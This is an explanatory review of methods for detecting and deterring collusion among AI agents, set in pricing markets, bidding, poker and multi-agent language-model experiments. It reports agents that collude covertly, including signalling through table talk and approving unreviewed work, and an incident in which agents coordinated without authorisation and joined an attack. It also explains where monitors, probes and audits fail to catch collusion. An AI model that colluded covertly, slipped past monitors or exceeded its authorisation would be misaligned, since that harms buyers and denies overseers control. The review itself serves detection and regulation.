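Researchers often call a group of AI systems emergent, or more than the sum of its parts, without a test that could prove them wrong. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that, at a minimum, a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. They argue that simpler measures are not enough because mutual information does not separate synergy from redundancy. Ten agents that copy one signal and ten that play complementary roles might both predict an outcome well.

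Emergence in this sense is different from collusion. Riedl and Rosas note that perfectly synchronised or cloned components provide only redundant information. Three copies of a pricing program that always charge the same varying price would have no synergy, although they might form a perfect cartel. Pairwise tests would easily detect the link between their prices, so a monitor needs both pairwise tests and a search for synergy.

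The choice of definition is a serious difficulty. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to partial information decomposition, with no consensus on the best. One common alternative sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts that the two sources provide alone. For the three bidders, this raises the redundant information from 0.585 to 0.918 bits and the synergy from 0.333 to 0.667, so the same bids appear to contain twice as much synergy. Riedl uses this alternative as a check and calls it conservative about synergy. But with two sources,

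synergy = joint information − the two separate amounts + redundancy,

so a larger estimate of redundancy always gives a larger estimate of synergy.

No definition can have every property that researchers want. One such property is the identity axiom, under which two independent choices share no information about a record that simply lists them. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that this axiom conflicts with Williams and Beer's axioms if no component may be negative. In the exclusive-or example, a record of all three prices contains only 2 bits, since two prices determine the third. Each price provides 1 bit about the record, and under the identity axiom no two prices share any of it. The three prices therefore contribute 3 bits in total, so some other component has to be negative.

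Williams and Beer's own measure violates the identity axiom, which affects Riedl's test of pairs. The target in that test is a record of both agents' next guesses. Two agents that ignore each other but tend to repeat their own last guesses would get a positive synergy score, because the measure counts the information each agent gives about its own next guess as redundant. The common alternative has the same flaw. Riedl compares each score with scores from shuffled data to correct for errors, but a shuffle that also breaks up each agent's habits would not correct this one.

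Shared feedback can also make agents look coordinated when they aren't. When the total is too high, all ten agents are told so and lower their guesses, much as shops that share a supplier all raise prices when the supplier's costs rise. Riedl tried two ways to remove this effect, subtracting each agent's steady trend over time and subtracting the behaviour of simulated agents that only search for the midpoint. The table gives the p-values for synergy in pairs, with guesses sorted into three categories. A value below 0.05 counts as evidence of synergy.

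| Effect removed | Plain prompt | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Simulated midpoint search | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The two corrections lead to opposite conclusions about which prompts produce synergy. Riedl prefers the second because it is stricter and models the task directly. That is reasonable, but someone monitoring a real market would rarely know so precisely how independent systems should behave.

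Measuring synergy accurately does not show what caused it. Riedl and Rosas recommend randomly varying a factor, such as the prompts, before claiming that it produced the coordination. They also ask researchers to report the parts, target, time interval and definition of synergy they chose, along with a second definition that could give a different result.

### The cost of searching every group

Twenty systems form 190 pairs, 1,140 trios and 1,048,555 groups of two or more. If the systems were independent, testing every group at the usual 5 percent level would produce more than 52,000 false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, a monitor can set the threshold for each test to 5 percent divided by the number of groups.

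Suppose each system chooses a high or low price by coin toss, and the monitor looks for groups in which the number of high prices is even, as it always is in the exclusive-or example. The table shows roughly how many periods of data the search needs. The last column shows how many it needs for about a 50 percent chance of finding a group that follows the rule only 60 percent of the time.

| Search | Groups tested | Rule always holds | Rule holds 60% of the time |
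|---|---|---|---|
| One suspected trio | 1 | 5 | 70 |
| All trios | 1,140 | 15 | 380 |
| All groups | 1,048,555 | 25 | 710 |

The amount of data needed grows slowly here because the monitor knows which rule to look for. Otherwise, it would have to estimate how often each combination of prices occurs. Twenty systems with two prices each have 1,048,576 combinations, and at one price change every 15 minutes it would take 30 years to see each combination once. Small samples also tend to inflate estimates of mutual information, which is partly why Riedl reduced the guesses to two categories in the main analysis and tested only pairs and trios.

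A full decomposition becomes impractical even sooner. It has 4 components for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas consider six or more sources intractable. They suggest shortcuts such as analysing all trios and combining the results, but this would miss the coordination among the four shops, whose trios all look independent. Another shortcut, O-information, gives a single number for the balance between redundancy and synergy, but the two can cancel out.

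A monitor needs far less data if it has reason to suspect particular systems, for instance because they exchange messages or always bid in the same auctions. It can then test a few groups thoroughly instead of searching all one million.

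## Detecting collusion from actions, model internals and audits of one system

Methods for detecting collusion differ in how much a monitor must see. Some require only a record of every player's actions, while others also require the players' messages or the internal state of every model. One kind of audit requires only a single seller's own record, and it is the strongest reason to think that a monitor doesn't need to examine the rest of the market.

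### Which players help each other

Competitors normally make decisions that help themselves, so a player whose decisions keep helping one rival may be colluding. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) turns this idea into a measure called the collusion table and tests it on three-player poker.

The monitor needs a record of every decision and an estimate of each player's expected value, which is the player's average winnings from a given position. It compares the expected values just before and just after each decision and adds up the changes. In this made-up example, each row shows how one player's decisions changed everyone's expected winnings.

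| Decisions by | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +4 | −3 |
| B | +4 | −1 | −3 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +2 |

A and B each lose 1 through their own decisions and gain 4 through the other's, so together their decisions raise their combined winnings by 6, all at C's expense. The same calculation gives −3 for A and C, and −3 for B and C. A weak player who gives up good hands also helps opponents, but has no reason to favour one of them.

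The method doesn't assume any particular pattern of behaviour, so it can catch colluders that invent a new tactic. In a larger game, a monitor should look at the whole table, not just one pair at a time. If A helps only B, B helps only C, and C helps only A, no two of them help each other, but the table still shows the circle.

Relying on expected values is the weak point, because the value of a poker hand depends on how everyone will play the rest of it, so the monitor has to assume some normal way of playing. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) avoids this assumption by measuring the mutual information between players' actions. The method detected different degrees of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and the paper extends it to poker. But mutual information doesn't show who gains from the connection,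 and comparing players two at a time would miss the exclusive-or rule.

### Rigged tenders with some honest bidders

Companies that rig a tender agree on a winner, and the others submit slightly higher bids to make the tender look competitive. Economists search for such bids with screens, which are statistics about the distribution of bids in a tender and require no data other than the bids.

Screens work less well if some bidders are honest, because their bids hide the pattern. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) deals with this by calculating the screens for subgroups of bids. One common screen is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. If three cartel members bid 100, 103 and 104, and two honest companies bid 112 and 124, this screen is lower for the three cartel bids than for all five.

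| Bids included | Standard deviation ÷ average |
|---|---|
| All five | 8.9% |
| The three cartel bids | 2.0% |
| The next most similar three bids | 4.6% |

The five bids together look ordinary, but one of the ten possible groups of three looks unusual. Wallimann and colleagues feed a range of such screens into a machine-learning program that predicts whether companies rigged the tender.

Honest bidders can also submit bids that are close together, for example because they use the same supplier, and the chance that some three of them will do so rises with the number of bidders. Because the program learns from how past cartels behaved, it could miss AI bidders that collude in other ways. If they stay out of each other's tenders, for example, there might be no cluster of bids to find.

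### Comparing actions with messages

When several AI agents work for one organisation, the monitor may know exactly what they should achieve together and can measure how far they fall short. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *COLOSSEUM* for teams of language models that assign software jobs, transfer hospital patients or schedule meetings. The agents discuss the task, then each makes its own choices. Because the team's reward is a sum of individual rewards, the monitor can calculate, without running the team again, the reward that any other set of choices would have produced.

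They use two kinds of regret:

- The team's overall regret is the best total reward it could have earned minus the total it did earn.
- An agent's own regret is what it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn.

Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected coalition minus the average regret of its members. If A and B have regrets of 0 and 1, while C and D have regrets of 2 and 4, the advantage of A and B is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, which means that on average they came closer to their best possible results than C and D did.

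This measure can miss a harmful pair. Suppose A and B agree to take the two best jobs, C and D take the best of the remaining jobs, and an agent earns nothing for doing a job that another has taken. No agent could then gain by changing only its own choice, so all four regrets are 0 and the advantage is also 0.

Nakamura and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.4, rate the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. They compared teams in which two agents had a private channel with teams that had only a public one. The two agents' instructions didn't mention collusion in one version and told them to maximise their joint reward in another. The table shows how many of the 19 models tested crossed each threshold.

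| | Any rise in coalition advantage | Message rating up by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 | 2 |
| Private channel and instruction to maximise joint reward | 15 | 15 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel, usually without showing it in their messages. The evidence that most models tend to collude is weak. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would show some rise in advantage by chance, and 11 or more out of 19 would do so about a third of the time. The two columns also use different thresholds, since any rise in advantage counts but the rating must rise by a full point. The result for agents with the instruction is much harder to explain by chance, which would produce 15 or more rises only about 1 percent of the time.

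A private channel also lets two agents communicate more, so they might do better simply because they divide their work sensibly. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra communication.

Measuring actions and measuring messages still give different results. Across the 19 models, the rise in advantage was slightly negatively correlated with the rise in message ratings, both with the instruction (−0.14) and without it (−0.24). Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only messages would flag these agents and miss others that gained an advantage without discussing it.

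The team's total reward can also be misleading. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared supplies usually gained an advantage when told to benefit themselves, while the team's overall regret stayed at its normal level. Total reward fell clearly when they were told to damage the team even at their own expense.

To calculate coalition advantage, a monitor must know which agents to suspect. Nakamura and colleagues chose the coalition themselves, so they could calculate its advantage. Someone monitoring twenty unknown agents would have to repeat the calculation for every group that might be colluding.

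### Probes on every agent

A monitor with access to the models' internals can also examine their activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether an agent is colluding.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, combined probes across groups of four agents in these steps:

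1. Record each agent's activations at the end of its public messages.
2. Train a probe to separate colluders from honest agents, and use it to give each agent a score.
3. Combine the agents' scores into one number for the group.
4. Raise an alarm if that number is above a threshold.

They tried five ways of combining the agents' scores or activations. The simplest takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which suits a group with exactly two colluders. Two more train another classifier on the scores or the activations. The last measures how similar the four agents' activations are, without using the probe.

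The training data came from committees that chose between two options, such as which of two patients should get a liver transplant. In half the runs, two of the four members had secret instructions to push for the worse option and a private channel for planning. Of these 50 colluding runs, Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 in which both colluders coordinated and voted as instructed.

They then tested the detectors, without retraining them, on 72 runs of work such as code review, stock analysis and news writing, and on 40 runs of blackjack. In the blackjack runs, one colluder counted cards and signalled the count to its partner through ordinary-sounding table talk.

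The table below shows the AUROC of the best of the five methods for each model and task. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | Committees | Other work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
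| gpt-oss 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The blackjack result is striking because Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs by reading the messages, even when it was shown examples of the collusion used to train the probes.

Choosing the best method after seeing the results makes the detectors look more reliable than they would be in use, where the method has to be chosen in advance. Rose and colleagues found no method that was best everywhere. In blackjack with gpt-oss, comparing the agents' activations gave 0.99, but subtracting the low scores from the high ones gave 0.40. With DeepSeek-R1, comparing activations gave only 0.76.

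A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most colluding runs when few false alarms are allowed. With Llama on the other kinds of work, the best method caught only 38 percent of colluding runs at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of honest runs.

The detectors' accuracy also depended on how many other agents were present. With Qwen3 and two colluders, the best score on the other kinds of work fell from 0.88 in groups of four to 0.64 in groups of eight. It rose to 0.74 when four of the eight colluded. In blackjack, all five methods stayed close to 1.00 in the larger groups.

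### What the probes respond to

In these tests, only the colluders had been instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, asked whether the probes detected the decision to collude or just the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all running Qwen3 14B. Some agents received the same secret instruction as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along with it, and they refused to take part. A probe trained as Rose and colleagues describe could not tell colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88 percent of colluders and 85 percent of refusers.

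Rose and colleagues had checked for accidental patterns by training a probe to tell apart two random halves of the honest agents, but the probe could not. That check could not reveal this problem because neither half had the instruction.

Training a probe to treat refusers as honest raised its AUROC for separating the two kinds of agent to 1.00. But when Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction and the private messages from the text and recomputed the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The same test gave values between 0.75 and 0.80 with two other models and in a code-review task. Most of the probe's success therefore came from the instruction, although the agents' own words carried some information.

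Mohsin and Rahman identify two other ways in which tests can exaggerate a monitor's accuracy:

- A monitor that scores a conversation after the vote can use the result. Simply flagging anyone who voted for the colluders' option gave an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. Two language models that judged the conversations fell from 0.97 to 0.67.
- A probe may beat monitors that read public messages because those messages contain little evidence. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. At 1 percent false alarms, the best possible reader of the agents' public positions would catch about 5 percent of attempts, compared with 86 percent for the probe.

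Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether the decision itself can be detected from activations. They gave another set of agents a single prompt that let each one choose whether to join, so a probe trained on these choices could not rely on differences in instructions. The probe separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. It still reached 0.73 on the original colluders and refusers with the instruction deleted.

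This probe is not yet a practical monitor. Its best version caught 45 percent of attempts with a 1 percent false alarm rate. If one conversation in 1,000 involved collusion, checking 1,000 conversations would produce about ten false alarms and a 45 percent chance of catching the real case.

In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into the agents' weights (their learned parameters), so that no prompt mentioned it. The probe that had mostly relied on the instruction separated these agents from honestly trained agents almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). It worked nearly as well on public messages written before any colluder had argued for the target. The training may have left some other trace in the agents' activations, so these results don't prove that the probe detected a goal.

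Rose and colleagues are still right that activations contain evidence that the public conversation lacks, and that this evidence carries over to new tasks. It could help when a monitor can't see an agent's instructions, for example because an attacker has hidden them in a document. But the near-perfect scores no longer show that probes can detect a decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman did not repeat the blackjack test, where the colluders also had instructions, so the same doubt applies to its results.

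Collusion that nobody requested remains the hardest to detect. Rose and colleagues ran pairs of agents that had to review each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. Detectors trained on instructed collusion had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.73, and the agents' written explanations showed a plan to collude in only 2 of the 229 cases. Rose and colleagues could not tell whether the agents in the other cases colluded or just used poor judgement. Mohsin and Rahman tested a probe on other episodes from the same line of research, in which agents discussed the collusion openly. The probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89.

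Probes make it easier to search for colluding groups. Mohsin and Rahman look for the group whose average score is furthest above everyone else's, with an adjustment for group size. For any given size, that group consists of the agents with the highest scores, so a monitor of twenty agents has to compare only 19 groups instead of about a million. This shortcut works because each agent has its own score. It would miss collusion among agents that look normal individually and stand out only when examined together.

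### Auditing one seller's prices

All these methods require data on every suspected colluder. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit of a single seller that doesn't require access to its rivals' algorithms.

A pricing program has regret if another price would have earned more, given what its rivals charged at the time. When the two shops from the first price table both charge the high price, each earns 4 but could have earned 5 with the low price, so each has a regret of 1 per period. When both charge the low price, neither has any regret. The calculation keeps the rivals' prices as they were, so a colluder's regret is the same even if a price cut would have started a price war.

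The audit uses a strict version called calibrated regret. It groups periods by the price the seller charged and checks, for each group, whether another price would have earned more. An example shows why the grouping matters. Two sellers offer an identical good that costs nothing to make. Buyers always want 2 units, and the possible prices are 1, 2 and 3. Both sellers charge 3 half the time and 1 the other half. The table shows what one seller earns and what it would have earned at other prices.

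| Seller's prices | When the rival charges 3 | When the rival charges 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As charged | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Always 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 instead of 3, otherwise the same | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

No fixed price would have earned the seller more than its actual average of 2, so a test against fixed prices would show no regret. Calibrated regret is 0.5 per period, because the seller would have earned more by charging 2 whenever it charged 3. A follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), also gives an example in which the calibrated version is needed to exclude algorithms that promote collusion.

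The auditor can ignore the rivals' programs because rivals affect the seller's profit only through how much it sells at each price. The auditor can estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices if the seller's program sometimes varies its price at random and records the probability of each choice. The original audit required the program to have some chance of choosing every price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* drops this requirement by testing a pessimistic estimate of regret, so sellers need not waste money on prices they know are bad.

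A seller's costs may also be unknown. The auditor therefore calculates plausible regret, the lowest regret consistent with any cost that it considers possible. For a chosen limit r and a small error probability α, Hartline and colleagues define the test so that:

- a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, if its record is detailed enough;
- a seller whose plausible regret is at least 2r fails with probability at least 1 − α.

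A seller between these limits may pass or fail.

### What passing the audit means

Passing the audit is good evidence that a seller's prices were close to the most profitable replies to its rivals' prices. If every seller in a market passes with almost no regret, the prices approximate a correlated equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium in which players' choices may be linked. In the earlier market with three price-setting shops, the only correlated equilibrium is for all three to charge the competitive price of 0.667. A market of twenty sellers would then need one audit per seller, or twenty in total, however many groups the sellers could form.

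One system's pass is much weaker evidence about the market. When A and B collude in the three-shop example, C's price is its best reply to theirs. C therefore has no regret and passes, although buyers pay more than they would under competition. Firms that collude by staying out of each other's markets can all pass, because each charges the most profitable price in a market it has to itself.

The limit on regret also has to be very tight in some markets. In the same example, A charges 0.783, 17 percent above the competitive price, but its regret is only 0.010, about 2 percent of its profit. An auditor would have to set r at 0.005 or less to be fairly sure of catching A. Collusion is easier to catch when products are close substitutes. In Calvano's test market, when both sellers charge the monopoly price, each has a regret of about 22 percent of its profit.

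Uncertainty about costs can hide A's collusion. A's true cost is 0, but its price of 0.783 would be the best reply to the other shops' prices if its cost were about 0.20. An auditor who considered that cost possible would find no plausible regret. Experiments in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* confirm that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's cost may fail to detect prices above the competitive level.

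Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion either. A program that always charges the high price while its rival always charges the low one fails with a regret of 1 per period, even though it is losing money rather than colluding.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud proposes another test of pricing algorithms, which looks for an effect of retraining that appears only when they are colluding. A less demanding version uses only observational data from a single algorithm.

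### The baseline problem

A detector needs an estimate of how the same systems would behave without colluding, and that depends on which systems are present. Theory can sometimes supply this baseline, as with the Nash price in Calvano's test market. That price falls as more sellers enter, so a monitor has to keep recalculating it, which requires knowledge of costs and demand that a regulator may not have.

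The alternative is to observe how the systems normally behave, which Nakamura and colleagues suggest for tasks where nobody can work out the best possible result. But normal behaviour may already include collusion, as it did in Lee's market with Gemini and Claude sellers. A monitor based on normal behaviour in that market would accept prices close to a cartel's.

A baseline from one setting can also cause false alarms in another. Mohsin and Rahman set a probe's threshold to give 1 percent false alarms on one task, then applied it to another. The false alarm rate rose to 2.5 percent when the threshold was moved from committees to code review, and to 4.0 percent in the opposite direction. In the test with goals trained into the weights, the same kind of threshold caused alarms in 21 percent of runs with honestly trained agents and 28 percent of runs with the unmodified model.

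Mohsin and Rahman recommend resetting the threshold using honest conversations from the new task. This doesn't require examples of collusion, but it does require knowing that the conversations are honest. Experimenters can arrange this by controlling the agents' instructions, but a regulator watching a real market usually cannot. Researchers studying German petrol stations could at least compare stations that used pricing software with stations that did not, but that comparison isn't possible in a market where AI systems have always set the prices.

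## How deployment structure affects which systems coordinate

Two pricing programs may coordinate because their owners bought them from the same vendor, or because both can post to the same message board. People choose the vendor and set access to the board before the programs interact, and can change both without retraining a model.

### One vendor for many rivals

Competing firms that never deal with each other can still end up with aligned prices if they use the same vendor's pricing program. The best-known case is RealPage, the largest US provider of software that recommends rents to apartment owners and managers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), each landlord signed its own agreement with RealPage. Two of RealPage's products then used a common model to recommend rents to all of them, based on confidential data from competing landlords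 such as signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The products also had rules called guardrails, which could override the model and tended to push rents up.

The US Justice Department alleges that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings for users of RealPage's software.

The three price-setting shops from earlier show how much a common vendor could matter. Each shop sells 1 minus its own price plus 0.25 times the sum of its rivals' prices. Suppose the vendor sets its clients' prices to maximise their joint profit, and every other shop sets its own price to maximise its own profit.

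| Shops that use the vendor | Clients' price | Other shops' price | Profit per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| A and B | 0.783 | 0.696 | 0.459 |
| All three | 1.000 | – | 0.500 |

A tester who knows that A and B share a vendor also needs to know whether C uses that vendor, because A and B charge 1 if it does and 0.783 if it doesn't.

A vendor could also arrive at these prices by mistake. Suppose its program changes all three clients' prices at the same time and uses each shop's own sales to estimate how many customers a price rise drives away. A shop that raises its price by 0.1 alone loses 0.1 in sales, but if all three do so, each loses only 0.05, because customers can't switch to a cheaper rival. The program therefore underestimates by half the sales a shop would lose by raising its price alone, and ends up at the cartel price of 1. If it varied each client's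 price at separate random times, it would estimate that loss correctly and end up at the competitive price of 0.667.

Nobody in this example agreed to anything or tried to collude, but buyers pay as much as if the shops had colluded. The single-seller audit described earlier would detect this. When all three shops charge 1, each earns 0.5 but could have earned 0.5625 by charging 0.75, so its regret is 12.5 percent of its profit.

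### What the RealPage settlements change

RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department lets landlords keep using a common vendor but restricts how it uses their data. With limited exceptions, the software may base a recommended rent only on the owner's own confidential data and public information. RealPage may train its models on other confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.

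Landlords must also be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases. An uneven limit can raise rents by itself. If the software lets a rent rise by up to 5 percent at a time but fall by only 2 percent, a $1,000 rent can go up to $1,050 when demand rises and then come down only to $1,029 when demand returns to normal.

A ban on pooling confidential data would not have prevented the vendor's mistake in the shop example, because the program used only each client's own sales. The program could have corrected the mistake by using rivals' advertised prices, which the settlement allows because they are public.

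The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for another defendant, the property manager Willow Bridge, would forbid the company from agreeing with competitors, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product. Owners could use such an agreement to coordinate in the meta-game.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). By July the department had also reached settlements with four landlords, according to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*. A coalition of states is still suing RealPage. The court refused to dismiss their case around the start of October, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against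 RealPage* (2026).

In a separate class action by renters, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers. According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, the renters' claims against RealPage continue. Estimated overcharges, which range from 2 to 13 percent depending on the local market, partly determine each renter's share of the money. The companies deny wrongdoing and the court has not ruled on the allegations, so these estimates are not court findings.

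Monterose (2026) reports in *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* that a federal court has temporarily blocked New York from enforcing part of a law meant to restrict rent-pricing software.

### When agents choose their own partners

A vendor links its clients whether or not they choose to be linked. Agents that choose their own partners may create another kind of link. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites Papachristou and Yuan (2025) as early evidence that language models often link to others like themselves, a preference known as homophily.

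Homophily, the tendency of agents to link to similar agents, could make it easier for them to enforce a bargain. Suppose five agents run on one model and five on another, and each agent links to all the others on its own model and to none on the other model. Any two linked agents then have three partners in common, each of which could punish one for cheating the other. If agents linked only to those on the other model, no linked pair would have a common partner. An owner who deploys two models to prevent collusion might therefore achieve little if the agents group themselves by model.

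How likely this is depends on which kind of similarity leads agents to prefer one another. An agent might prefer others with the same role or interests, regardless of which model they run on.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues contrast their results with homophily, because they found no sign that two copies of a model collude more than two different models do. But they assigned the pairs, so their experiment tests how systems behave with a given rival and doesn't show which partners they would choose.

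### Shared channels and copies

A shared message board can connect many agents at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated through one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August 2026 and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on the board without authorisation, and that about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face.

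Twelve hundred agents form 719,400 pairs, and tests of those pairs in isolation would not have included the board. A shared board also gives a pair information it would otherwise lack. If A can read there that B cheated C, A can refuse to deal with B. The kind of punishment by common partners described earlier can then happen among agents that have never met.

One company ran all these agents, so the incident is good evidence that supposedly separate agents can coordinate on a large scale, but it provides little evidence about whether agents working for rival companies would.

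Copies of one model may be able to coordinate without a communication channel. If shops A and B run identical programs that receive identical information and use no randomness, they always set the same price. In the first price table, that leaves only two outcomes, 4 each or 1 each, so neither shop can gain by undercutting the other. Coordination that requires different roles is harder for copies. Two identical bidders can take turns only if something distinguishes them, such as a number or a different cost.

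### Changing the game

Owners and regulators can try to prevent collusion by changing the rules under which systems interact. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of collusion between learning agents in games where the situation changes over time and each player sees only part of it. The paper reports theoretical and experimental evidence that three interventions in such games reduce collusion.

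The two shops that earn 4 each at high prices and 1 each at low prices keep their bargain only if their discount factor is high enough. The table shows how some example changes to the game raise that threshold.

| Change to the game | Lowest discount factor that sustains high prices |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| A shop gets a reward of 1 for breaking the bargain | 0.40 |
| Shops see each other's prices one period late | 0.50 |
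| Each shop pays an average fine of 1 per period while both prices are high | 0.50 |
| Both the delay and the fine | 0.71 |

None of these changes would stop a pair of pricing programs that adjust prices daily from colluding, because their discount factor is close to 1. Very patient sellers stop colluding only when collusion no longer pays more than competition. In this example, the average fine would have to be at least 3 per period, the difference between the 4 that collusion pays and the 1 that competition pays.

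These changes can also harm coordination that people want. Two robots that see each other's movements late may be less able to collude, but they are also more likely to crash into each other.

### Fines from an outside system

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested fines on language models. They placed two firms in a market with two goods. Each firm can make one good more cheaply than its rival, and each chooses how much of both to produce. If each firm sells only the good it makes more cheaply, each has a monopoly.

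The market comes from an earlier study by Lin and colleagues (2024). The price of each good is 100 minus half its total output. A unit of the first good costs one firm 40 and the other 50, and these costs are reversed for the second good. The table shows what happens in three cases.

| | Output of cheaper good | Output of other good | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
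| Complete division | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |
| Lopsided output | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 |

The experiment compared three sets of rules. Under the first, the firms maximised profit. Under the second, their prompts also prohibited collusion and dividing the market, but there were no penalties. Under the third, one program checked the public record for signs of collusion and another applied penalties from a published list that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a governance graph. A firm could receive a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit in that round, and finally a suspension. Good behaviour restored its normal status.

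Their condition for deterrence is that the probability of a penalty times its size must be at least the gain from collusion. With the numbers in the table, each firm gains 356 per round by dividing the market. A 35 percent fine costs a firm 630, so it would have to expect a fine in at least 56 percent of rounds to be deterred. With a 100 percent fine, 20 percent of rounds would be enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested three pairs of identical models and three pairs of models from different providers. They ran each pair 15 times under each set of rules, for a total of 90 runs per set. They graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms divided the market than they would in Nash equilibrium. The table gives the average grades.

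| Models | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, two copies | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, two copies | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two copies | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

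The governance graph lowered every pair's grade, and severe cases fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. The prohibition alone hardly changed the average, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini divided the market more when it was in place. By contrast, in pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, a similar instruction usually brought GPT-5 Mini's prices close to cost. The results may differ because a model can recognise a high price as collusion more easily than specialisation, which also has innocent causes.

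The grades don't measure harm to buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that the agents in Lin's study often settled on lopsided outputs of about 80 and 5. Buyers then pay 57.5 in the table of prices, less than under ordinary competition, yet such a run would get the worst grade. The outside system also penalises the kinds of specialisation and concentration that the grades measure. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that fines change the behaviour they target, but weaker evidence that they protect buyers.

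Profits fell by 16 percent under the governance graph, partly because of the fines themselves. The firms did not learn to comply immediately. Across the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no warnings or penalties.

### Regulating only the largest firms

A regulator may not need to control every system in a market. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) studied language models that choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. When these models competed with each other, they restricted output and kept prices well above the Nash level. Prices peaked at twice the Nash price according to the main text, although the abstract's wording implies three times.

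In markets with firms of different sizes, the larger firms produced less than in Nash equilibrium, while the small ones produced about as much as in equilibrium or more. Deshpande and Jacobson then made a few of the largest firms choose the most profitable response to recent market results (a "best response"). This brought prices down to the Nash level, even though language models still ran the other firms.

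The earlier quantity market shows why partial regulation can work. Suppose five equal firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus total output. If they collude perfectly, each produces 0.1 and the price is 0.5. Now suppose some of them must play best responses while the others keep producing 0.1.

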